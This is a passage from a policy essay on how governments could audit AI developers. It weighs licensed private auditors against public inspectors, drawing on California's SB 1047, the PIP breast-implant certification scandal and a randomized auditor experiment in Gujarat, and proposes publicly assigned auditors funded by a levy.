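Governments could leave much of this work to licensed private auditors. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Private firms can pay higher salaries, expand faster and serve several countries. Their weakness is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays them. Stein and colleagues similarly say that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives.

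A private certifier paid by the company it inspects can miss serious safety problems. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a certifier it paid, approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it. EU rules now require medical device certifiers to make an unannounced visit to manufacturers at least once every five years.

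The best evidence on how to improve private audits comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

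The result may not fully apply to AI, because measuring smoke is simpler than judging whether a developer's monitors would catch a new kind of incident. But the conflict of interest and the remedy are the same. An AI authority could collect a levy from developers, choose the auditor for each one, and repeat part of each audit with its own staff. The EU already has part of this system, since the Commission can keep a standing list of independent experts and appoint them to evaluate models.

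Only a public authority can lawfully compel an inspection when a developer refuses, and only it should decide whether to restrict a model or impose a fine. It also has to decide which secrets to share with private firms, because each additional firm that holds a list of what a developer's monitors miss is another place from which someone could steal it. A small public team could therefore lead each inspection and handle the most sensitive records on site, while private specialists test the parts of the system they know better than the officials do.
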